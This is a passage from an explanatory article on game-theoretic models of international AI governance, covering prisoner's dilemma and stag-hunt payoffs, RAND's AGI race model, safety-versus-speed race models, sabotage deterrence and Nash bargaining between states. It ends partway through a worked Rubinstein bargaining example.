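# Game-theoretic models of international AI governance and the sources of bargaining power

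## The players, the payoffs and what bargaining power means

International AI governance is the set of rules, standards and agreements through which governments, companies and international organisations try to steer artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) found many overlapping bodies but none with the role that the World Trade Organization has in trade. The Council of Europe inventory they cite lists 154 regulatory initiatives by national authorities between 2015 and 2021 and 166 by international organisations. They expect the demand for global rules to last, because AI's effects and the firms that build it both cross borders. A state that regulates alone also risks falling behind one that does not.

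Analysts often use game theory to explain which governments, firms and universities can set the terms when they must agree on rules for AI, and why. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Analysts also talk about which country "holds the cards", but the phrase is ambiguous. It may mean that the country can block an agreement, or that it can take most of what the agreement is worth.

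### The players and their cards

A player is any person or organisation that makes its own choice in the situation under study, such as a country, a firm or a university. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists AI companies, the chip supply chain, academia, states and international organisations among the actors that shape AI.

Most accounts put the United States and China first. The United States draws its bargaining power mainly from chips, because its export rules can deny a rival the specialised processors that train and run AI models. China draws its power mainly from minerals. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, according to US government estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

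The European Union has a large market, and a firm that wants to sell there must meet its rules. Sometimes the firm finds it cheaper to meet them everywhere, as Apple did when it moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after an EU mandate. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, use that case to illustrate the "Brussels effect", though they doubt that EU rules on AI will spread the same way. Like every government, and unlike any company, the EU also has the legal authority to bind firms on its territory and punish those that disobey. It lacks a strong position in the technology. Chatham House, a London think tank, points to its small chip industry, few leading AI companies and limited talent. Middle powers are states other than the two giants that have enough resources, or enough control of some input, to affect an agreement. They vary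 a great deal. The Netherlands matters because a Dutch firm, ASML, makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need.

Frontier developers, the firms that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, control the models. They could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or regulation, according to *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Chip makers such as Nvidia share control over the supply of chips with the government that licenses their exports, and the two sometimes disagree about how to use that leverage. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, vocally opposes strict export controls.

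Universities hold talent because they train the researchers everyone else wants to hire, but they once held more. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, a post for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), recalls that the first message on the internet's predecessor passed between university computers in 1969. For two decades, the US government set the research agenda, universities built the technical foundations, and private firms worked within that framework.

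Convening bodies are the organisations and host governments that bring the other players together, set the agenda and decide whom to invite. Their bargaining power comes from legitimacy, because others may accept a rule from a forum they regard as fair when they would reject the same rule from a rival.

### Payoff tables and two games

A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, and it need not stand for money. A payoff of 3 rather than 2 means only that the player prefers the first outcome to the second. When outcomes depend on chance, the differences between payoffs also show how strong the player's preferences are. A payoff table lists each player's payoff for every combination of choices.

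Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to limit how they develop AI. Each must now decide whether to keep to the limit (cooperate) or break it (defect), without seeing the other's decision. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Both tables use the numbers from Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In the first table, 3 has been added to every payoff to remove the minus signs, which doesn't change either state's choice.

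Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets one more by defecting in either case, and the same holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

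Coordination game, of the kind known as a stag hunt:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that the 2 and the 3 have swapped places. Each state now gets more when both keep the limit than when it breaks the limit alone. This creates two equilibria. If both cooperate, neither gains by switching alone, since its payoff would fall from 3 to 2. If both defect, neither gains by switching alone, since its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that it assigns to B cooperating. A's expected payoff is 3*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from defecting, so cooperating is better when *p* is above one half.

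Suppose A announces, before either state chooses, that it will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma the announcement is useless. B has no reason to believe it, because A does better by defecting, and even if B did believe it, B's best reply would be to defect and get 3. In the coordination game the announcement can lead both states to cooperate, because if B believes it, B's best reply is to cooperate, and A then does best by keeping its word. The announcement still isn't evidence of A's intentions. A state that had already decided to defect would announce the same thing, because it gets 2 if its partner cooperates and only 1 if its partner defects. But B only needs to think the chance that A will cooperate is above one half, and a modest amount of inspection can help raise B's confidence to that level.

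Players who face a prisoner's dilemma only once need some means of enforcement to cooperate (Barrett 1999). Here, a penalty of 2 for any defector would be enough, because it would cut the payoffs from defecting to 1 and −1, below the 2 and 0 from cooperating. No world government exists to impose such a penalty, but states that face the same dilemma repeatedly can punish each other. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of spy satellites, which each side can leave alone on the understanding that attacking the other's satellites would bring an attack on its own. The threat of punishment sustains cooperation only if both sides care enough about the future.

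Much of the argument over AI treaties is about which table applies. Someone who thinks the first state to build a very advanced system will gain an enormous lead gives the highest payoff, 3, to defecting alone, while someone who thinks a race endangers the winner too gives it to mutual restraint. The tables don't show which view is right. Fearon complains that in this style of analysis most of the work is deciding what the states' preferences are, and that the theory offers no guidance on that.

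### Whether there is a deal, and who gets what

More seriously, both tables contain only one way to cooperate. Real treaties can take many forms, and the parties disagree about which to choose.

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a house sale. Aruna will sell for anything above £50,000 and Mohan will pay up to £70,000, so a sale creates a gain of £20,000 for them to share, which economists call the surplus. At £51,000 Mohan gets nearly all of the surplus, and at £69,000 Aruna does. Bargaining power is a player's ability to obtain a larger share of the surplus. It concerns how the players divide the surplus rather than whether or how soon they agree, so a player who is essential to a deal may still gain little from it.

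In Fearon's model, states face the two problems in sequence. They must first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, and then enforce the one they have chosen, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement becomes easier because they would lose more future cooperation by cheating. But the long horizon also makes the terms matter more, because each side will have to live with them for years. Both may therefore hold out for better terms, delaying the agreement or preventing it altogether.

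Relations between the United States and China show the difference between the two questions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments have also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. A warning channel leaves little to divide, since each side gains from knowing early. Access to chips is different because the United States may count China's gains in computing power as a loss. Days before the Trump-Xi summit, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data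 centres, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the new curbs would test the truce.

### Five sources of bargaining power

A card's value depends on how much it improves its holder's position in the bargain, which it can do in five main ways.

The most familiar source of bargaining power is a good outside option. A player's outside option is what it gets if the parties reach no agreement. If another buyer makes Aruna a firm offer of £63,000, Mohan can no longer have the house for £55,000, even if Aruna would much rather sell to him. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in means of enforcing agreements, applies the idea to an AI treaty. A state well ahead in the race may prefer to keep racing, and the state behind may then have to offer concessions to get it to join. But a lead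 gives a state this power only if racing is worth enough to it. The paper finds that even a state with an 80% chance of winning could rationally join, given plausible values for the prize and for the risk of catastrophe.

Patience means being able to wait. Someone who has been out of work for a long time may take almost any wage, and an employer who knows this can keep most of the gain from hiring them. Players can also prepare in advance to wait longer. A union can build up a strike fund, for example. Muthoo recalls that the British government under Margaret Thatcher had the Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before it faced the miners' union.

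A player also gains bargaining power by being hard to replace, because this worsens the other side's outside option. The only plumber who will come out on a Sunday can charge more than one of twenty available on a Monday, because the customer's alternative is a flooded kitchen. A large market share doesn't always make a supplier hard to replace. China mines 36% of the world's antimony, another metal with military uses, but a buyer it refuses can find other suppliers at a higher price. China's share of gallium is 99%, so a buyer would have almost no other supplier until new plants open. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of automated policy analysis, found a similar pattern in simulated negotiations. The players approached most often were those who held what others needed, with China first at seven approaches and the EU's AI Office next at six.

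The ability to commit gives a player bargaining power by limiting its own freedom. A shop assistant whose employer forbids discounts can credibly refuse to haggle. Governments do something similar when they make public pledges before trade talks, so that backing down would hurt them at home. The danger is that both sides commit. Clifton illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and each would gain by conspicuously throwing out the steering wheel first. If both do so, they crash. Commitment can also make promises more trustworthy. A builder who takes payment only on completion gives the customer reason to trust that the work will be finished, and a state that can bind itself in this way may obtain agreements that a less trustworthy one cannot.

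One side in a negotiation may have better information, as when only the seller of a used car knows the condition of its gearbox. This private knowledge can win that side a larger share, but it can also wreck the deal because the other side suspects a bluff. Muthoo treats strikes and wars partly as wasteful ways of proving a claim that words could not prove. In AI, the advantage lies mostly with developers, who understand their systems better than regulators do. The IGCC post argues that governments with no part in building the technology lose sight of where it is going, but adds that the firms do not fully understand their models' capabilities either.

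### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show that a leader will refuse a treaty if its chance of winning is high enough and its fear of disaster low enough, but someone still has to estimate both values. Analysts who want facts usually turn to history, which offers few close parallels. They most often cite the US nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, but even that comparison is disputed. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that trained models are software that people can copy, and that an advantage in AI comes in degrees, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

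Current disputes involve the right players and real stakes, but they are unresolved. In November 2026, China's suspension of its ban on mineral exports to the United States was about to expire, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* interpreted Beijing's threat of countermeasures as a sign that China was considering retaliation. On 24 November China extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027. The extension could reflect weakness or patience, and an observer would need to see the next few moves to know which.

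War games and simulations let researchers observe many rounds of bargaining that have never happened in reality. Participants don't face losing a real election or war, so these exercises are better at showing how people reason than at predicting what a government would risk. They can also get the structure of a deal wrong while getting the participants right. In one *GPS-Bench* run, Nvidia and Microsoft each picked the other as a partner for supplying computing power to a US research programme. In reality, both firms committed resources to the programme but made no bargain with each other. The simulation had left out the convener of the federal programme, to which six companies had made parallel pledges.

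## Formal models of a race between two states

Whether a race to build advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game depends on the payoffs, which many analysts assume. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND instead derive the payoffs from a few features of the race. They model a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

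### The RAND model

In one model, two countries each make a single, simultaneous choice between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI first whatever they choose, so holding back makes the race slower and safer but doesn't prevent it.

The country that gets there first receives a payoff of *A*. The other receives *B*, which is what it gains from adopting a technology that somebody else built. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If one races while the other holds back, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. Finally, if either country races, both pay a cost *c*, which covers misuse of the technology, loss of control over it and conflict between great powers. A country's expected payoffs are therefore:

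- both hold back: 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*
- it races alone: (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*
- it holds back alone: *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*
- both race: 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*

Racing raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x* whatever its rival does. The chance goes from 0.5 to 1 − *x* if the rival holds back, and from *x* to 0.5 if the rival races. Coming first rather than second is worth *A* − *B*, so the expected gain from racing is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

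The cost of racing, however, depends on the rival. A country that races against a restrained rival imposes the cost *c* on both of them. If the rival is already racing, both bear *c* anyway, and a second racer adds nothing to it. A country should therefore always race against a racing rival, but it should race against a restrained one only if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. In that case, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is greater, joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, and the game is a coordination game.

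Abraham and colleagues give the algebra without numbers. If, for example, *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, the gain from racing is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table shows one country's payoffs when the shared cost is small and when it is larger.

| What happens | *c* = 5 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the other holds back | 77 | 62 |
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| Both race | 65 | 50 |
| It holds back, the other races | 53 | 38 |

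With a cost of 5, a country gets 77 from racing and 70 from restraint if its rival is restrained, and 65 from racing and 53 from restraint if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 65 each, although joint restraint would have given them 70 each. With a cost of 20, a country that abandons joint restraint falls from 70 to 62, so neither has a reason to do so. But if both are already racing, a country that stops alone falls from 50 to 38, so the race is also stable.

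### How much trust restraint needs

When both outcomes are stable, a country has to ask how likely its rival is to hold back. The RAND report doesn't calculate the necessary probability, but it follows from the payoffs. Call the probability *p*. Racing brings the gain of 12 for certain. Restraint avoids the cost *c*, but only if the rival is restrained too, so it saves *pc* on average. Restraint therefore pays when *pc* is at least 12, or in general when

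*p* ≥ (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*.

With *c* = 20, the threshold is 12/20, or 0.6. A country that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 50% should therefore race, even though both countries know they would be better off if both held back. With *c* = 60, the threshold falls to 0.2, and a fairly suspicious government could still reasonably hold back. With *c* = 13, it is about 0.92. With *c* = 5, it is 2.4, which is higher than any probability can be, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

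The confidence each state needs that the other will comply is a more useful measure of a treaty's prospects than whether the race is a coordination game. A treaty that only just makes it one is nearly as hard to reach as a treaty that falls just short, because each state must be almost certain of the other. If each state is 50% confident and needs to be 60% confident, inspections or a summit that slightly raises confidence can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The same measures would do little if the threshold were 92%.

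The result depends heavily on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the things that future work might change, and a small change to the numbers shows how much it matters. Suppose the danger from one racer lowers each country's payoff by 5, and the danger from two lowers it by 20. Racing alone still gives 77, and joint restraint still gives 70. But a country whose rival is racing now gets 53 by holding back and only 50 by racing too, which makes this a game of Chicken. The first country to commit credibly to racing gets 77 and leaves its rival with 53. Commitment is therefore a source of bargaining power here, unlike in either of the standard tables.

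### Repeated choices

Governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, with both countries choosing again in each one. AGI arrives with a fixed probability *h* in each round, and the game ends when it does.

The threat of later punishment can sustain cooperation in an ordinary repeated game, but it is weaker here because AGI arrives only once. A country that starts racing and builds AGI in the same round never faces punishment.

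Suppose for now that the countries earn nothing before AGI arrives. Both have promised to hold back, and each will race in every later round if the other breaks the promise. A country that cheats gets better odds only if AGI arrives in that first round, so the expected advantage is 12*h*. If AGI doesn't arrive then, the rival starts racing too and the contest is even again. Either way, someone will be racing when AGI arrives, so cheating makes the cost *c* certain. Cheating is worthwhile only if 12*h* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 5, restraint holds as long as *h* is below 5/12, or about 42%. A game that is a prisoner's dilemma when played once can therefore support restraint when repeated, but only while the countries think AGI is unlikely to arrive in the current round.

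In practice, a round lasts as long as the rival takes to notice cheating and respond. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a year. If detection takes a year, *h* is 0.5 and the agreement in this example fails. If detection takes a month, *h* is about 0.06 and the agreement holds easily. Verification therefore matters even when nobody can impose a penalty, because it shortens the period in which a cheater might win outright.

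In one respect, the model overstates how easy it is to sustain restraint. A country's odds depend only on what both countries are doing in the current round, so a country that cheats in secret loses its head start as soon as its rival responds. In reality, it would probably keep some of its lead. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the chance of AGI arriving stays constant, though they acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If it does, the threat of punishment will weaken as AGI gets closer.

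The calculation changes again if countries earn returns from incremental progress in the rounds before AGI. A long wait strengthens the agreement if joint restraint earns more per round than joint racing, since breaking it would sacrifice a long stream of income, but undermines it if racing earns more. With *h* at 10%, nine rounds pass on average before AGI arrives. A restrained country that earns 1 less per round then loses 9 over the wait, which is more than the 5 it gains by avoiding the shared danger. Firms can sell much of what a fast pace produces, so an agreement would need to allow profitable AI products that don't bring AGI closer.

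### Capability, hostility and what rivals know

The two countries in the RAND model are equally capable and have the same information. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), whose model much of this literature builds on, makes neither assumption. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner has chosen a safety level of 0.8, its project has an 80% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

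A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, neither of the two teams knows its own capability or its rival's. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(2*e*). Teams therefore choose more safety when there is less enmity between them. They also choose more safety when µ is larger, because cutting safety has less effect on who wins when capability varies more between teams.

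The next table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with µ = 1.5 and shows the chance that the race ends in disaster.

| What each team knows | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 25% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know whether cutting corners will help. When capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind has a strong reason to take risks, while a leader far ahead has less reason to. Which effect is stronger depends on the enmity between teams. In this example, making capabilities public is slightly worse than having each team know only its own when the rivals are bitter, and slightly better when they are milder. Adding teams usually makes the race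 more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. A large field is then likely to contain a very capable team that wins without taking risks.

In this model the best score always wins, which is implausible for a research project. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a decisiveness parameter, which measures how reliably the state with the better performance wins. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 95% chance when it is 6.

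More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety improves a state's odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness is harmful. In an example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is lower. The warning from Armstrong and colleagues about too much information is therefore correct for a close contest between enemies who are both near the end of the race, but may be wrong much earlier.

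Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Both states then invest less in safety, because being careful lowers a state's own chance of winning while its rival shares the benefit.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of private information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the United States would give up a race it seemed to be losing and accept Soviet demands. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. Instead of winning concessions, the bluff gave the United States a reason to build faster. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. The case fits the model only loosely, because the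 main danger was the size of the two arsenals, whereas the model is about accidents that happen when a state develops something new too hastily.

### Laggards and safer technology

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when states will use a technology before they have learned to control its risks. In their model, two states gain knowledge by chance over time, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

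In this model, a close race is the most dangerous kind when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or when the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much chance. Such a laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy gambles on technology that it doesn't yet understand, because it can't win otherwise, and the leader may take more risks in response. If this laggard catches up, it can compete with a safer version of the technology, and the danger falls.

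Stafford and colleagues' second result is that safety research can make a race more dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that the most powerful version of a weapon would cause a disaster 40% of the time, and both states consider it too risky to use. If engineers cut the risk to 15%, and that is low enough to tempt the states into using the weapon, the danger rises from zero to 15%. Once states are using the weapon, further improvements do reduce the danger. This casts doubt on the idea that rivals can always safely share safety research. It may be better to share it after a large advance than after each small one.

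Stafford and colleagues study the least dangerous equilibrium whenever there are several, so their results describe states that have coordinated as well as they can. Even then, openness, closeness and safety research can each make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the circumstances. But more enmity never makes the race safer, either in their model or in that of Armstrong and colleagues.

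### Sabotage as a threat

States can also slow each other down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a series of games in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the first, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds potential AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the contest less stable. Cooperation, in the form of support for non-proliferation, becomes possible only when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology.

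The last step matches the RAND model, where restraint becomes stable once the shared loss is high enough. But repeated play can help restraint in the RAND model and makes matters worse in Root's, because more rounds give each side more chances to attack as well as to punish cheating.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They focus on superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would respond to a state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. They compare this with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

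The worked example gives a rough idea of how large the threat of sabotage would have to be. With *c* = 5, a country gains 7 by breaking away from joint restraint. A 50% chance of sabotage that would reduce its payoff by 20 would be enough to deter it, because the expected loss of 10 exceeds the gain.

The rival's reason for carrying out the threat is less clear. If it responds to a racer by racing too, it gets 65. If sabotage works perfectly and restores joint restraint, it gets 70, less whatever it expects to lose from retaliation. It will therefore prefer sabotage only if that expected loss is below 5. In general the limit is *c*, the shared danger that sabotage would remove. This weakens the idea, because the threat is needed only when *c* is below 12, and in those cases neither country has much reason to risk a war. A country too far behind to race has a stronger motive. Its alternative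 is 53, so it would accept an expected loss of up to 17, which on these numbers makes its threat the most believable.

Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat isn't credible for more practical reasons. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it. Mazarr worries most that both sides would watch each other so nervously that a misreading could start the war they feared. He adds that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because the nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation,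 whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since published a response to critics. The original proposal already contains a partial answer to the first objection, since the sabotage it describes ranges from covertly spoiling a model's training to physically attacking infrastructure. A state that corrupts one training run doesn't need to destroy hundreds of buildings. But covert action doesn't help with the missing threshold. It is also a poor deterrent if the victim can't tell sabotage from an ordinary technical failure, because the victim won't know it is being punished.

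Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other's progress closely and, above all, make their societies and AI systems harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In the RAND model, greater resilience means a higher *B*, the payoff of coming second. If both countries raised *B* from 40 to 80, the gain from racing would fall from 12 to 4. Restraint would then be stable even with *c* at 5, though each side would need to be at least 80% confident that the other would hold back.

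A practical advantage of resilience is that a country can start building it without anyone else's agreement. It works less well if a single breakthrough can give the winner overwhelming power. Mazarr thinks this is unlikely because he expects progress to come in many small, uneven steps, but he accepts that a single sharp threshold could change his conclusion.

### Which payoff is in dispute?

People who argue over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt don't all dispute the same payoff.

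Writers disagree about how much more first place is worth than second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". If he is right, *A* − *B* in the RAND model is enormous, and restraint can be stable only if the shared danger is enormous too. Babic and Wong (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They conclude that AI is closer to a stag hunt, because one country's use of a model doesn't prevent another from using it, and anyone can download and run the models of the Chinese firm DeepSeek. In the worked example with *c* = 5, they would be right if second place were worth more than 75.

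This argument is stronger for commerce than for security. Two countries can both use the same model to cure a disease, but they can't both have a military advantage over each other. A government that cares mainly about military power may therefore value second place very little, even if the software is free.

The gain from racing depends on how much it improves the odds of winning. Abraham and colleagues note that haste might cause minor accidents, a public backlash and then delay. If a restrained country still won 45% of the time, the gain from racing would be only 3, and restraint would be stable at *c* = 5 without any change to the prize.

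The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, focuses on the danger of the technology. Unlike in RAND's model, both sides can decide not to build it, in which case each gets 0. If one side builds it, there is some probability that that side loses control of it and both suffer a disaster. Otherwise the builder wins, and its gain equals the other side's loss. A side that could build alone should refrain when the expected harm from disaster exceeds the expected gain from winning. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, it should refrain when the probability of disaster is above 50%. If a disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

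This answers a claim by the commentator Hunter Ash, quoted in the essay, that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash's figure is right only for someone who thinks losing control would be no worse than winning would be good. The essay notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more. At exactly 10%, deterrence works only if a disaster would be more than nine times as bad as victory would be good. A treaty would depend on what governments believe, which may differ from what the heads of AI firms tell interviewers.

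The essay also points out that the fear of losing never turns its stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If nobody builds, nobody loses, so the size of a possible defeat doesn't affect the temptation to break a pause. This is correct but leaves out how much trust the pause would need. Take a 20% chance of disaster, with disaster nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it is at least 44% confident that the other will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% confident. (Both figures are worked from the essay's assumptions.)

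This makes Aschenbrenner's position look stronger. He argued that an arms control agreement would be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy, which could be true even in a stag hunt. The essay itself says that verification and assurance are the hard part. Once both sides accept that the danger is large, the remaining disagreement is whether anyone could detect a breakout in advance.

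The fear of losing has a different effect in the RAND model because AGI always arrives. Even under joint restraint, each country has an even chance of coming second, so a worse defeat widens the gap between *A* and *B* and can turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. The essay's model is the better choice if a lasting pause is possible, and RAND's is better if an agreement could only slow development. Neither model can settle which of these is true, because that depends on technology and enforcement.

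### Two countries that are not alike

A symmetric model can show whether restraint is possible but not which state has more bargaining power. In the RAND model, both countries get a payoff of 70 from joint restraint because Abraham and colleagues gave them the same payoffs and beliefs. They list unequal payoffs and differing perceptions among the factors the model leaves out.

Suppose the two countries disagree only about the danger. The first puts the shared cost at 20 and the second at 5. The first knows that the second will race whatever the first does, so its best reply is to race as well. By their own estimates, the first then gets 50 and the second 65. An enforceable agreement to hold back would give each of them 70, a gain of 20 for the first country but only 5 for the second. Because the second has less to lose without an agreement, it can more easily threaten to walk away, and can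 ask for chips, technology or market access in return for signing. The country that takes the danger more seriously is therefore in the weaker bargaining position, even if its estimate is correct.

Because the two states differ in capability, they have different things to trade. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The pact is self-enforcing because each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. When the rewards of leadership are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the gap in capability between the rivals.

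## Formal models of bargaining and coalitions among many players

A country that would lose little without a treaty can ask for something in return for signing, but the race models don't show how much. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to calculate this. Under the Nash bargaining solution, each side gets the value of its outside option plus half of the surplus, which is the deal's value beyond the two outside options combined.

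### Outside options and patience

Suppose a deal is worth 100, and the two sides would get 50 and 20 without it. The surplus is 30, so each side adds 15 to its outside option and the split is 65 to 35. If the weaker side's outside option rises to 40, the surplus shrinks to 10 and the split becomes 55 to 45. The weaker side would also get 45 if its own option stayed at 20 and the stronger side's fell from 50 to 30. A state can therefore improve its terms by building its own chip industry or by cutting off its rival's chips, though cutting off the rival doesn't improve what the state gets if the talks fail.

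The same calculation shows how much one country would pay another to sign a treaty when they disagree about the danger of a race. Without a treaty, the worried country expects 50 and the relaxed one 65. Mutual restraint would give each of them 70, a combined gain of 25. If they can pay each other, the Nash solution splits this gain equally, which leaves the worried country with 62.5 and the relaxed one with 77.5. The worried country should therefore expect to pay its rival 7.5 to sign. The basic model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* leaves out such payments because it gives cooperation the same value for both sides.

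Nash listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, for example that no other deal would be better for both sides, and proved that only one rule meets them all. The rule is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. When the sides value each unit of the surplus equally, they split it equally. When one side is more afraid of failure, it gets less. Suppose two sides with outside options of zero are dividing 100, and one is so cautious that it would accept a certain 25 in place of an even chance of 100. If it values money at its square root, which fits that attitude, it gets about 33 and the bolder side gets about 67.

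Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, point out that bargaining solutions are normative guidelines for dividing a surplus. A utilitarian would maximise the sum of the payoffs, and an egalitarian would maximise the smaller payoff. An analyst who uses the Nash solution as a prediction needs some reason to think that actual bargaining leads to it.

Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982 supplies one. One side proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes its own proposal in the next round. Waiting is costly. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and each round of delay costs A 10% of whatever it eventually gets and B 20%. Call A's share when A proposes *x*, and B's share when B proposes *y*. Each proposer offers the other side just enough to make refusing pointless, so

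100 − *x* = 0.8*y* and 100 − *y* = 0.9*x*.

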